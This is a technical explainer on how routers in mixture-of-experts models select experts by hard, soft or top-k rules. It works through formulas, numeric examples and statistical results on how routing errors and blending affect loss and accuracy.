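# Soft and hard selection among expert modules, and how routing errors become task failures

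## Routers, experts, and hard and soft selection

Many AI systems contain several experts, components that could each process a given input, and a router that selects among them. An expert may be a small sub-network inside a language model, an add-on trained for one task, or a complete model. For each input, the router gives every expert a score. Under hard selection, the system runs only the expert with the highest score. Under soft selection, it runs all of them and averages their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Most large open language models now use top-k selection, an intermediate rule that runs the k highest-scoring experts and averages their outputs. Routers make mistakes under all three rules, but the rule influences how much a mistake affects the final result.

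### One token in one layer

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model from Alibaba, is a mixture of experts (MoE), meaning that routers assign its inputs to experts. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers revise. The model has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and 8 experts in each layer process any given token, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

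When a token's vector arrives, the router multiplies it by a table of learned numbers to get 128 scores, then keeps the eight highest and turns them into gate weights. The eight selected experts, each a small neural network with its own parameters, transform the vector separately. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight, sums the results, adds the sum to the token's vector and passes the vector on. The next layer has its own router and its own 128 experts, and the vector it receives already reflects the earlier choices. By the last layer, the routers have made 384 selections for this token.

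### The selection rules in formulas

Let $x$ be the input vector and $f_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$. The simplest router computes a linear score,

$$s_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x + \alpha_i,$$

where training sets the vector $\beta_i$ and the number $\alpha_i$. The softmax function then converts the scores of all $N$ experts into positive weights that sum to one:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{e^{s_1(x)} + e^{s_2(x)} + \dots + e^{s_N(x)}}.$$

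The map from $x$ to these weights is the gating function, a term that He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, reserve for the mathematics, keeping "router" for the component. Dense soft selection outputs $\sum_i g_i(x) f_i(x)$ over all $N$ experts. Top-k selection first finds the set $T$ of the k highest scores and renormalises within it:

$$g_i^{(k)}(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j(x)}} \text{ for } i \in T, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

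With $k = 1$ the surviving weight is always 1, and the output is simply that of the top expert. That is hard selection.

In an example with three experts, the scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0, and the outputs are the single numbers 10, 4 and −6. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which sum to 12.87.

| Rule | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Dense soft selection | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | 6.67 |
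| Top-2, renormalised | 0.622, 0.378, 0 | 7.73 |
| Top-1 (hard selection) | 1, 0, 0 | 10 |

The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Multiplying all three by ten gives the first expert a softmax weight of 0.993. Dense soft selection then behaves almost like hard selection, although it still runs all three experts.

Real models don't follow these formulas exactly. The Switch Transformer, a 2021 Google model, runs only the top expert but multiplies its output by the original softmax weight, which would give 5.74 instead of 10 in the example. It does this so that the router can be trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the router according to how a small change in its scores would change the model's error. If the weight were fixed at 1, a small change in the scores would not change the error.

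Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses different scores to select experts and to weight them. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) explains that the model's router passes each expert's score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, then adds a correction specific to that expert and picks the top 16. The router then computes the weights from the sigmoid scores without the correction. Designers use such corrections to spread work evenly, so an expert can be selected partly because it has been underused, and then receive a small weight.

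The meaning of "hard" also varies. In *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) apply it to any routing that switches each module on or off, even if several are on at once, and they classify top-k mixtures of experts as soft routing. The narrower sense, in which one expert is used at full strength and nothing else contributes to the output, is more useful for tracing errors.

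### Averaging outputs and averaging parameters

All the formulas above average the experts' outputs. A system can instead average the experts' parameters and run the resulting single network. For linear experts, the two methods give the same result because, as Pfeiffer and colleagues note, $(W + V)x = Wx + Vx$ for any two weight matrices.

In a nonlinear network, averaging the experts' parameters can give a different result from averaging their outputs. Suppose two equally weighted experts compute $\max(0, wx)$, one with $w = 1$ and the other with $w = -1$. At $x = 1$ their outputs are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. Their parameters average to 0, so the merged network outputs 0. Merging parameters saves computation because only one network has to run, but how well it works depends on how the experts were trained.

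### Where routing happens

Routing inside a layer, as in Qwen3, is the most fine-grained form. It happens for every token in every MoE layer, and each selection is a small part of the computation.

A router can also choose among adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a fixed model, usually for one task or language. It often makes one choice for a whole input, and that choice need not be learned. In an example from Pfeiffer and colleagues, a system producing dialogue in Swahili can combine a dialogue module with a Swahili module, because the task and language are known in advance.

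At the coarsest level, the experts are whole models, and a router chooses which one answers a user's query, so a single choice determines the entire answer. Soft selection also means something different at this level, because finished paragraphs cannot be averaged the way vectors inside a network can. A system that uses several models has to take a vote or have another component combine their answers.

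### What counts as a routing error

If the correct output in the three-expert example was 4, hard selection made a routing error, because it ran the first expert and produced 10 when the second would have produced 4. A routing error is a choice of experts that gives a worse result than another available choice that uses the same amount of compute. Without the equal-compute condition, every sparse router would be in error whenever running more experts would have helped.

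The oracle route is the best available choice for an input, found with knowledge of the right answer. In this example, it is the second expert if the system can use only one. No working router can follow the oracle route, because it would need the answer first, but researchers can compute it on test data. The routing gap is the difference in performance between the router's choice and the oracle route, here 6 units of error. This gap is an upper limit on what a better router could recover, because choosing with hindsight includes every output that was good by luck.

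The margin is the difference in score between the lowest-scoring expert selected and the highest-scoring one rejected. In the example, it is 0.5 under top-1 and 1.5 under top-2. A flip occurs when a small change in the input or the arithmetic changes which experts are selected. If a rewording lowers the first score by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3, the scores become 1.7 and 1.8. Top-1 flips to the second expert, while top-2 keeps the same pair. Dense soft selection rejects no expert, so it has no margin and cannot flip, though its weights still shift.

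That flip happened to produce the correct answer, so instability and error need separate names. A router's choice can be poor, unstable or manipulated. A poor choice sends a kind of input to an unsuitable expert reliably and by a wide margin. A choice is unstable when two experts are nearly tied and something irrelevant decides between them. A choice is manipulated when someone has crafted the input or tampered with the system to steer it. Manipulation may leave a large margin and look stable, so a check for near ties could miss it.

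The damage in each case depends on redundancy, or how well experts can replace one another on the same input. If the first two experts had both produced outputs close to 4, it would hardly matter which one ran.

### From blended experts to a single one

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) changed the error that a system of experts minimises in training. Earlier systems minimised the error of the blended output, $\|d - \sum_i p_i o_i\|^2$, where $d$ is the desired output, $o_i$ is the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ is its gate weight. Under this error, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, and many experts end up working on every case. The paper proposed minimising the expected error of picking one expert at random with probability $p_i$, which is $\sum_i p_i \|d - o_i\|^2$. Each expert must then produce the whole answer itself,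 and the experts specialise. With a logarithmic variant of this error, mixtures of 4 or 8 simple experts learned to tell vowels apart in about half as many training passes as ordinary networks, with the same 90% accuracy on new speakers. At test time the system still averaged the experts' outputs. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) arranged the gates in a tree. It argued for soft boundaries on statistical grounds, because a hard boundary cuts an expert off from the data just across it and so makes the expert's estimates noisier. For two experts, the first weight is $1/(1 + e^{-(v_1 - v_2) \cdot x})$, where $x$ is the input and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are vectors the gate learns, so training can set how sharp the boundary is.

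These systems ran every expert on every input. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, set all scores outside the top k to minus infinity before the softmax. Those experts get a weight of exactly zero, so the layer can skip them. They acknowledged that the cut-off creates "theoretically scary discontinuities" but had not seen it cause trouble in practice. They also thought that a router could learn only by comparing at least two experts. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, showed that routing to one expert (top-1) was enough. Their results for top-1 and top-2 routing are closer than the paper's summary suggests, and depend on how many slots each expert has for tokens (a token sent to a full expert skips the layer). With just enough slots for a perfectly even load, top-1 reached a set quality in 62.8 hours and top-2 in 80.1.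 With twice as many slots, top-2 was faster, at 68.7 hours to top-1's 72.8. Top-1's advantage was that it used fewer resources, and this advantage was greatest where memory was limited.

### What current models do

Few large models still use a single expert. According to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), in the most common design of 2026 each token selects its top k from many small experts. Some models also have a shared expert, which runs for every token regardless of the router. The Qwen3 models have no shared expert (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), but Qwen3.5 brought one back (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

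The table gives the number of routed experts that each token uses. The counts for the three newest models come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of open models, and most of the parameter shares come from his *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. The count for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B comes from *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025). That source ​lists the count under the name of the 120B model, but the 3.6 billion active parameters listed beside it are those of the 20B model.

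| Model | Released | Routed experts used | Shared experts | Share of routed experts | Share of parameters active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 8 of 128 | 0 | 6.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | 4 of 32 | not listed | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 10 of 512 | 1 | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 6 of 384 | 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 16 of 896 | 2 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
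| Tencent Hy4 | November 2026 | 8 of 256 | 1 | 3.1% | 6.4% |

The last two columns differ because every token also uses the attention layers, the shared experts and other common parts. Newer models tend to have far more experts and to use a smaller fraction of them, but k still varies from model to model. Raschka lists an NVIDIA model that uses 22 of 512 experts and a small model from Zyphra that routes each token to just one expert. A recent model from Meituan selects 12 from a pool that includes 128 identity experts, which return their input unchanged, so tokens routed to them need less computation.

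### Why cost favours sparse selection

With dense soft selection, Qwen3-30B-A3B would run 128 experts per layer instead of 8, which is sixteen times the expert computation per token. In general, the number of parameters in the routed experts grows with the total number of experts, $N$, while computation and traffic between chips grow with the number selected, $K$. Designers can therefore add experts to increase the model's capacity to store knowledge, with almost no extra computation per token.

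Shazeer and colleagues tested this by raising the total number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while keeping 4 experts active and holding computation at about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, than ordinary models that used the same amount of computation.

At current model sizes, hard selection also reduces data movement. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) considers a model with 896 experts per layer and 16 in use, the same counts as Kimi K3. Its routed experts occupy about 1,347 GiB, of which generating one token requires about 26 GB. Dense selection would require all of it for each token, 56 times as much.

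Sparse selection doesn't reduce storage, since any expert may be needed next and all of them must be kept somewhere. It also splits the work into small batches, which processors handle inefficiently. If 1,024 tokens pass through a layer together and each uses 8 of 128 experts, an expert receives 64 tokens on average. One response is to shrink the vectors that the experts work on. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that halving the vectors' width allows twice as many experts, and twice as many selected, with the same routed parameters, computation and traffic. Kimi K3 compresses its vectors this way, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584.

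Sparse selection matters more when the experts are whole models than when they are adapters. An adapter usually adds little computation to the model it modifies, so a system can often blend several. Soft selection among whole models requires running every model on every query.

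## What a wrong choice costs under each rule

### How often, times how much

A loss function turns an answer into a number that is higher for worse answers. Let $\ell_i(x, y)$ be the loss when expert $i$ alone handles input $x$ and the correct output is $y$. Let $\hat m$ be the expert that hard selection runs and $m^*$ the oracle route, the expert with the lowest loss. Where the two coincide, hard selection loses nothing, so the extra loss comes entirely from the inputs where they differ:

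$$E[\ell_{\hat m} - \ell_{m^*}] = P(\hat m \neq m^*) \cdot E[\ell_{\hat m} - \ell_{m^*} \mid \hat m \neq m^*].$$

Here $E$ is an average over inputs and $P$ is a probability. The left side is the routing gap, measured as loss. The right side is the probability of misrouting times the average loss gap on misrouted inputs.

How often a router finds the best expert is a poor guide to the damage its errors do, because the damage also depends on how much worse the chosen expert performs. A router that misses the best expert on 30% of inputs, with an average performance gap of 0.1 on those inputs, loses 0.03 overall. That is less than the 0.10 lost by a router that misses on only 5% of inputs but with an average gap of 2. Redundancy among the experts shrinks the average gap.

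The identity holds for any loss function. It also holds for a router deep inside a network if $\ell_i$ is the final loss when expert $i$ runs and everything after it runs as usual. But the increases in loss from errors in different layers don't simply add up, because changing the choice in one layer changes the input to later routers.

### A bound from the router's training loss

Computing the routing gap requires knowing the right answers. *FedWeave* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds a similar quantity using the loss the router minimises in training. Its system trains several adapters and one router across many devices or organisations that keep their data private. The system blends all the adapters during training but can run the top-scoring one alone afterwards.

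The proof assumes that each input belongs to one of several hidden types and that each type has one matching adapter. Let $g_\dagger(x)$ be the gate weight on the matching adapter, and let $S = E[1 - g_\dagger(x)]$ be the average weight that the router puts elsewhere. If choosing a wrong adapter adds at most $\Delta_{\max}$ to the loss, the extra loss of hard selection is at most $\Delta_{\max}$ times the probability of misrouting. On a misrouted input, some other adapter has at least as much weight as the matching one, so the matching one has at most half and $1 - g_\dagger(x)$ is at least $1/2$. The probability of misrouting is therefore at most $2S$.

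The remaining step links $S$ to the training loss, and here the proof relies on an assumption. Let $R$ be the loss with soft routing and $R_{\text{oracle}}$ the loss when the matching adapter always runs. Duan and colleagues assume that

$$c\,S \le R - R_{\text{oracle}} + \beta$$

for some constants $c > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$. A router with a low loss must then be putting most of its weight on the right adapters. The result is

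$$R_{\text{hard}} - R_{\text{oracle}} \le \frac{2\Delta_{\max}}{c}\,\big[R - R^* + A + \beta\big],$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest loss that this kind of router could reach, and $A$ is the amount by which $R^*$ exceeds $R_{\text{oracle}}$, or zero if it doesn't.

If the router's training loss were the weighted average of the adapters' separate losses, and each wrong adapter lost at least $\Delta$ more than the right one, the assumption would hold with $c = \Delta$ and $\beta = 0$. But FedWeave trains on blended adapters, and a blend can have a lower loss than the average of its members, so $\beta$ has to cover the difference. The adapters must also stay fixed while the router learns, and the log loss used for text has no upper limit unless it is clipped. "Oracle" here means the adapter that matches the input's type. Another adapter may do better on a particular input, so the true routing gap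 can be larger than the bound.

The bound can also be very loose. If the router always gives the matching adapter weight 0.28 and the other three 0.24 each, it never makes a mistake, yet $S$ is 0.72.

Hard selection made little difference to FedWeave's score. On a mix of text editing, arithmetic problems, sentiment classification and science questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.5872 with only the top adapter and 0.5883 with all four blended. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation across training runs, which was 0.0047 for the top-adapter version. Running one adapter cut the average response time from 3,177 to 2,147 milliseconds. The tasks were easy to tell apart, and the router had learned to use a different main adapter for each, so these scores are weak evidence about inputs that could plausibly go to several experts.

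### Averaging losses and averaging outputs

The training error that Jacobs and colleagues proposed, written here as $\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i$, is the expected loss of a router that draws one expert at random with probabilities $g_i$. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois call such a router a "stochastic switch". A weighted average of losses can never be lower than the smallest of them, so evaluating soft selection by averaging the experts' losses measures a random choice and will show no benefit from blending.

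Soft selection averages the outputs first and then incurs a loss on the result. That order matters when the loss $L$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$L\Big(\sum_i g_i f_i\Big) \le \sum_i g_i\,L(f_i).$$

The blend never does worse than the random draw. For squared error, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave the exact size of the gain. With $\bar f = \sum_i g_i f_i$ for the blended output,

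$$(y - \bar f)^2 = \sum_i g_i (y - f_i)^2 - \sum_i g_i (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) sets out the proof line by line. We write $y - f_i$ as $(y - \bar f) - (f_i - \bar f)$, square it and take the weighted average. The cross term contains $\sum_i g_i (f_i - \bar f)$, which is zero because the weights sum to one. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity.

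Krogh and Vedelsby called the last term the ambiguity. It measures how much the experts disagree, and it doesn't contain $y$, so a developer can compute it without knowing the right answer. They pointed out that a million identical networks provide no more information than one. The left side of the identity can't be negative, so the experts' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity. Strong disagreement therefore proves that at least one expert is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that they are all right, since they may share a mistake.

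The three experts from the previous section had outputs 10, 4 and −6 and weights 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. The table gives their squared errors for two possible correct outputs.

| Correct output | Top expert | Random draw | Ambiguity | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 28.4 | 21.3 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 32.4 | 21.3 | 11.1 |

The blend beats the random draw by 21.3 in both rows, but it beats the router's top expert only in the first. Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that the blend will beat the top expert, which is usually better than a random draw.

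Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the identity is "often erroneously cited as the reason why all ensembles work", although it holds only for squared error and an ordinary average. For log loss, they obtain a matching identity by replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answer. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the squared-error version to AI forecasters answering yes-or-no questions. A model that adds a lot of disagreement can be hard to replace in such a team, but the added disagreement helps only if the average error rises by less.

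### Mixing probabilities

A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token, and its log loss is $-\ln p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a system mixes its experts' probabilities, the result is $\bar p(y) = \sum_i g_i\,p_i(y)$. No term in this sum is negative, so $\bar p(y)$ is at least $g_j\,p_j(y)$ for any expert $j$. Taking logarithms,

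$$-\ln \bar p(y) \le -\ln p_j(y) + \ln \frac{1}{g_j}.$$

The blend's loss therefore exceeds expert $j$'s by at most $\ln(1/g_j)$, even if every other expert gives the correct token zero probability. The penalty is at most 0.69 for an expert with weight 0.5, 1.61 for 0.2 and 4.61 for 0.01. Hard selection has no such limit. If the chosen expert gave the correct token a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8, however well another expert would have done. Top-k selection keeps this bound for the experts it selects, but a rejected expert has weight zero, so its bound is infinite.

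Over a long text, the penalty depends on how the system sets its weights. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) applies the bound to a mixture that keeps raising the weights of the experts that have predicted well so far. Such a mixture loses at most $\ln(1/g_j)$ in total, however long the text is, where $g_j$ is the expert's starting weight. A mixture with the same weights at every step may incur the penalty at every step, and the corresponding bound in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) grows in proportion to the number of steps. With a weight of 0.5 and 100 tokens, the first bound is 0.69 and the second is 69.3. A router that computes its weights from the current input alone does not track which experts have done well, so only the second bound applies to it.

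The logarithmic training error that Jacobs and colleagues preferred has the same form,

$$-\ln \sum_i g_i\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2},$$

with $d$ the desired output and $o_i$ expert $i$'s output, as before. It treats each expert's output as the centre of a separate bell curve and mixes the curves, so it never scores the average of the outputs. Training with it pushes a soft router towards hard selection. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that, by the end of training, the gate nearly always gave one expert a weight close to 1.

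### Two experts that disagree

Suppose expert A predicts 10, expert B predicts 0, and one of them is exactly right. A is right with probability 0.8, and nothing in the input indicates when.

A router that always chooses A has a squared error of 0 when A is right and 100 when B is. Its expected error is $0.2 \times 100 = 20$, which is the misrouting probability times the loss gap. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the blended output is 8. It is off by 2 when A is right and by 8 when B is right, so the expected squared error is

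$$0.8 \times 2^2 + 0.2 \times 8^2 = 3.2 + 12.8 = 16.$$

Drawing one expert at random with the same weights would give an expected loss of 32. That is 16 more than the blend's loss, and the difference equals the ambiguity.

Now suppose an answer counts only if it is within 1 of the truth. Always choosing A fails 20% of the time. The blend always fails because it is off by 2 or by 8, even though its average squared error is a fifth lower than that of always choosing A.

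Let $q$ be the probability that A is right and $g$ the weight that the router gives it. The blended output is $10g$, and its expected squared error is

$$100\,[\,q(1-g)^2 + (1-q)g^2\,] = 100\,q(1-q) + 100\,(g-q)^2.$$

The first term is the error from not knowing which expert is right. The second is the error from using weights that don't match the true probabilities, and it is zero when $g = q$. Always choosing A means setting $g = 1$, which gives an expected error of $100(1-q)$.

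An overconfident router might give A a weight of 0.99 when A is right only 60% of the time. The blend's output is then 9.9, and its expected squared error is $0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 9.9^2 = 39.2$. The expected error would be 40 if the router always chose A, and 24 if it used weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so overconfidence loses nearly all of the improvement that blending could give. The table also includes an underconfident router, which gives equal weights although A is right 80% of the time.

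| A is right | Weight on A | Squared error, always A | Squared error, blend | Off by more than 1, always A | Off by more than 1, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 20% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.99 | 40 | 39.2 | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 40% | 100% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 20 | 25 | 20% | 100% |

The overconfident blend passes the within-1 test as often as A does because its output is almost the same as A's. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves a general version of this effect. Routers often divide their scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax, and a lower temperature makes the weights more extreme. If the outputs are bounded and near ties are rare enough, the difference in expected loss between soft and hard routing shrinks at least in proportion to the temperature.

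The example also illustrates the FedWeave bound. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average weight on the wrong expert is $S = 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. A wrong expert always adds 100 to the loss, so $c = \Delta_{\max} = 100$ and $c\,S = 32$. The soft loss is only 16 and the oracle's loss is zero, so $\beta$ must be at least 16, which equals the ambiguity. The bound is then $2 \times (16 + 16) = 64$, while the true excess is 20.

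### When blending beats choosing

Blending beats always choosing the likelier expert only when the ambiguity, which measures the experts' disagreement, is larger than the amount by which that choice beats a random draw. In the first case of the example, always choosing A beats the random draw by 12 and the ambiguity is 16, so blending beats choosing A by 4. If the experts always agreed, the two rules would give the same output.

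The guarantee that the blend does no worse than a random draw requires convexity, but convexity doesn't ensure that the blend beats hard selection. Absolute error, the distance from the right answer, is also convex. Always choosing A gives an expected absolute error of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, whereas the blend gives $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 8 = 3.2$, no better than the random draw. Squared error favours the blend because it penalises one large miss more than several small ones. A developer therefore needs to know how the harm from an error grows with its size before choosing between the rules.

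Pass-or-fail scoring isn't convex, so Jensen's inequality no longer applies. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) studied equal-weight averages of models that are expected to be equally good. They proved that adding models is guaranteed not to raise the expected loss if and only if the loss is convex. They then trained neural networks to tell melanomas from harmless skin growths. As they averaged more predictions, the log loss fell, but overall accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on those it would get wrong, because averaging removed the correct answers that individual predictions had reached by luck.

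The blend in the example always fails because it averages numbers. If the experts choose between two labels, a system can instead mix their probabilities and output the likelier label. Suppose each expert gives its own label a probability of 0.99. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the mixture gives A's label a probability of 0.794 and still outputs it, so it is right 80% of the time, as A is. Its expected log loss is 0.50, compared with 0.93 for A alone. Blending leaves accuracy unchanged here and brings the system's confidence closer to its accuracy.

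The weights must also reflect real uncertainty. For squared error in the example, the blend beats A whenever $g$ lies between $2q - 1$ and 1, which is between 0.6 and 1 when $q = 0.8$. If the router is overconfident, its weight on A is still in this range, so the blend beats A by less than it could. Equal weights fall outside the range and make the blend worse than A alone. Scores learned for another purpose, such as spreading work evenly, may not behave like probabilities at all, and calibration methods exist to correct them.

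*From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for users whose data mix several tasks. Under squared error, and with experts that apply different linear maps to the same features, the best fixed blend for a user has weights equal to the true proportions of the tasks. Wrong fixed weights add a loss that grows with the square of the mismatch, as in the two-expert formula. But when a user's data are mixed, a router that recognises each input's task does better than any fixed blend. In the example, recognising which expert is right would remove the remaining 16 units of error, which no fixed weights can do.

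Blending can even beat the oracle route when the correct answer lies between the experts' predictions. If the correct answer is 8 and the experts predict 10 and 0, the better expert has a squared error of 4, while a blend with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives exactly 8. He and colleagues prove that when such blends are consistently better than any single expert, top-1 routing has an error that more training data can't remove.

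### Blending inside a network

Jensen's inequality applies to blended answers, but an MoE layer blends hidden vectors, which later layers transform. If $N$ is the rest of the network and $h$ is the blended vector, the final loss is $L(N(h))$, which is generally not convex in $h$ even when $L$ is convex in the answer.

Suppose that the rest of the network computes $N(h) = |h|$, which two standard units can do as $\max(0, h) + \max(0, -h)$. One expert outputs 1, the other outputs −1, and the correct final answer is 1. Hard selection gives the right answer whichever expert it picks, because $|1| = |-1| = 1$. Soft selection with equal weights averages the two outputs to $h = 0$, so the final answer is 0, an error that neither expert would have caused alone.

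The guarantee holds if everything between the blend and a convex loss is linear. It therefore covers averaging the experts' final token scores before the softmax, because log loss is convex in those scores. The log-loss bound for mixing probabilities doesn't extend to experts in a hidden layer, because it requires each expert to produce a complete prediction and these experts produce only vectors.

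A blend can also give later layers a vector unlike any they normally receive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines a related problem in experiments where researchers overwrite a network's hidden vectors to learn what those vectors do. An unnatural vector can activate units or circuits that are normally inactive in that context and so change the network's behaviour. The paper concerns deliberate edits, but averaging two ordinary vectors can also produce one the network has never received. For example, if a network has only received 1 and −1, their average, 0, is new to it. The later layers of a top-k model train on blended vectors and can adapt to them, but when developers combine separately trained experts, the later layers have not been trained on such blends.

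## Statistical results on choosing one expert or averaging several

The calculations so far took the gate weights as given. In practice, a router must learn from limited examples which expert does best, so its scores are noisy.

### The highest score is usually too high

If ten experts are equally good and a router estimates the quality of each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, each estimate is right on average. The highest of the ten, however, exceeds the true quality by 1.54 on average, because picking the highest estimate favors experts whose quality was overestimated. With 100 experts, the average excess is 2.51. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three candidates whose true values are a fixed distance apart. The last column below is the probability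 of a wrong choice times that distance, the smallest loss a wrong choice can cause.

| Distance between true values | Best candidate chosen | Average overestimate | Minimum expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

An overestimate does no harm by itself. It is largest when the candidates are equally good, and in that case it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The loss is greatest when the candidates differ by about as much as the noise, because mistakes are then fairly common and fairly serious.

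Choosing the expert with the highest score also favours experts with noisy scores. If one of ten equally good experts has errors three times as large as the others', it gets the top score about 31% of the time instead of 10%. Even if its true quality is lower than the others' by one standard deviation of their errors, it still gets the top score about 21% of the time. The standard correction is to shrink each score towards the average, and to shrink noisy scores more. If true qualities vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 3 implies a quality of about 1.5 when the error has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.3 when it has a standard deviation of 3. A router that outputs one number per expert gives no measure of how noisy each number is, so the correction works only if training has already built it into the scores.

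Dense soft selection can't switch abruptly from one expert to another, but an error that raises one expert's score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to every other expert's by about 2.7.

### Learning to choose and learning to average

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the same choice applies to every input. There are $M$ fixed predictors and $n$ examples with known answers. A selector uses the examples to pick one predictor, while an averaging rule uses them to set the predictors' weights. The excess risk is the expected loss of the resulting predictor minus that of the best single predictor.

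Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, proved that under squared loss, no method that selects one of $M$ predictors using $n$ noisy examples can guarantee an expected excess risk below a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{(\log M)/n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise. Their proof constructs $M$ situations, in each of which a different predictor is better than the rest by $(\sigma/2)\sqrt{(\log M)/n}$ and the rest are tied. That gap is too small to detect reliably from $n$ examples, so every selector chooses wrongly in at least some situations, and each wrong choice gives an excess risk equal to the full gap.

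Averaging can do better. Their rule starts with equal weights and, after each example, multiplies each predictor's weight by $e^{-\text{loss}/\beta}$ and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then uses the average of the weights over all the steps. Under suitable conditions, its expected excess risk is at most

$$\frac{\beta \log M}{n}.$$

For log loss, $\beta = 1$ is enough. The bound then follows from the one in the previous section, since a predictor with a starting weight of $1/M$ gives a total penalty of at most $\ln M$, or $(\ln M)/n$ per example. For squared loss with normally distributed noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$, the result holds if $\beta \ge 2\sigma^2 + 2L^2$, where $L$ is the largest difference between any predictor and the true function.

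Ignoring constants, $\sqrt{(\log M)/n}$ is 0.0215 and $(\log M)/n$ is 0.00046 with 100 predictors and 10,000 examples. It takes four times as much data to halve the first, but only twice as much to halve the second. If extreme outcomes are so common that only the variance is sure to be finite, the guarantee for averaging also slows to $\sqrt{(\log M)/n}$.

The proof about selectors relies on predictors that disagree strongly. On the paper's scale, each predictor has a risk of about 1/2, while their equal-weight average has a risk of about $1/(2M)$. The ambiguity is therefore very large, but a selector does not benefit from it.

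Whether averaging beats selection also depends on the loss function. *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification* (Lecué, 2007) examines a range of losses for yes-or-no classification. When scoring counts only right and wrong answers, the best possible rate is $\sqrt{(\log M)/n}$, and picking the predictor with the fewest errors on the examples achieves it, so averaging has no advantage in rate. The same is true of the hinge loss, which is a straight line for outputs between −1 and 1, so no blend can beat its best member. For losses that curve more, averaging reaches $(\log M)/n$ and selectors can't, even when few inputs are close to equally likely to have either label.

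Averaging does not always achieve the faster rate, either. Lecué and Mendelson (2013), in *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures*, studied the same exponential weights without the final averaging over steps. For a low temperature (here, a small $\beta$), they constructed a case in which, with high probability, nearly all the weight goes to a predictor whose excess risk is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is the statistical counterpart of the overconfident router in the two-expert example.

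They also described conditions under which choosing is as good as averaging. The Bernstein condition roughly rules out near-ties for first place between predictors that behave very differently. Under squared loss, it holds if, for example, the true function is one of the candidates. When the condition holds, both selection and low-temperature weighting reach a rate of $(\log M)/n$. The slower rate for selectors is therefore a concern when experts perform almost equally well but give different answers.

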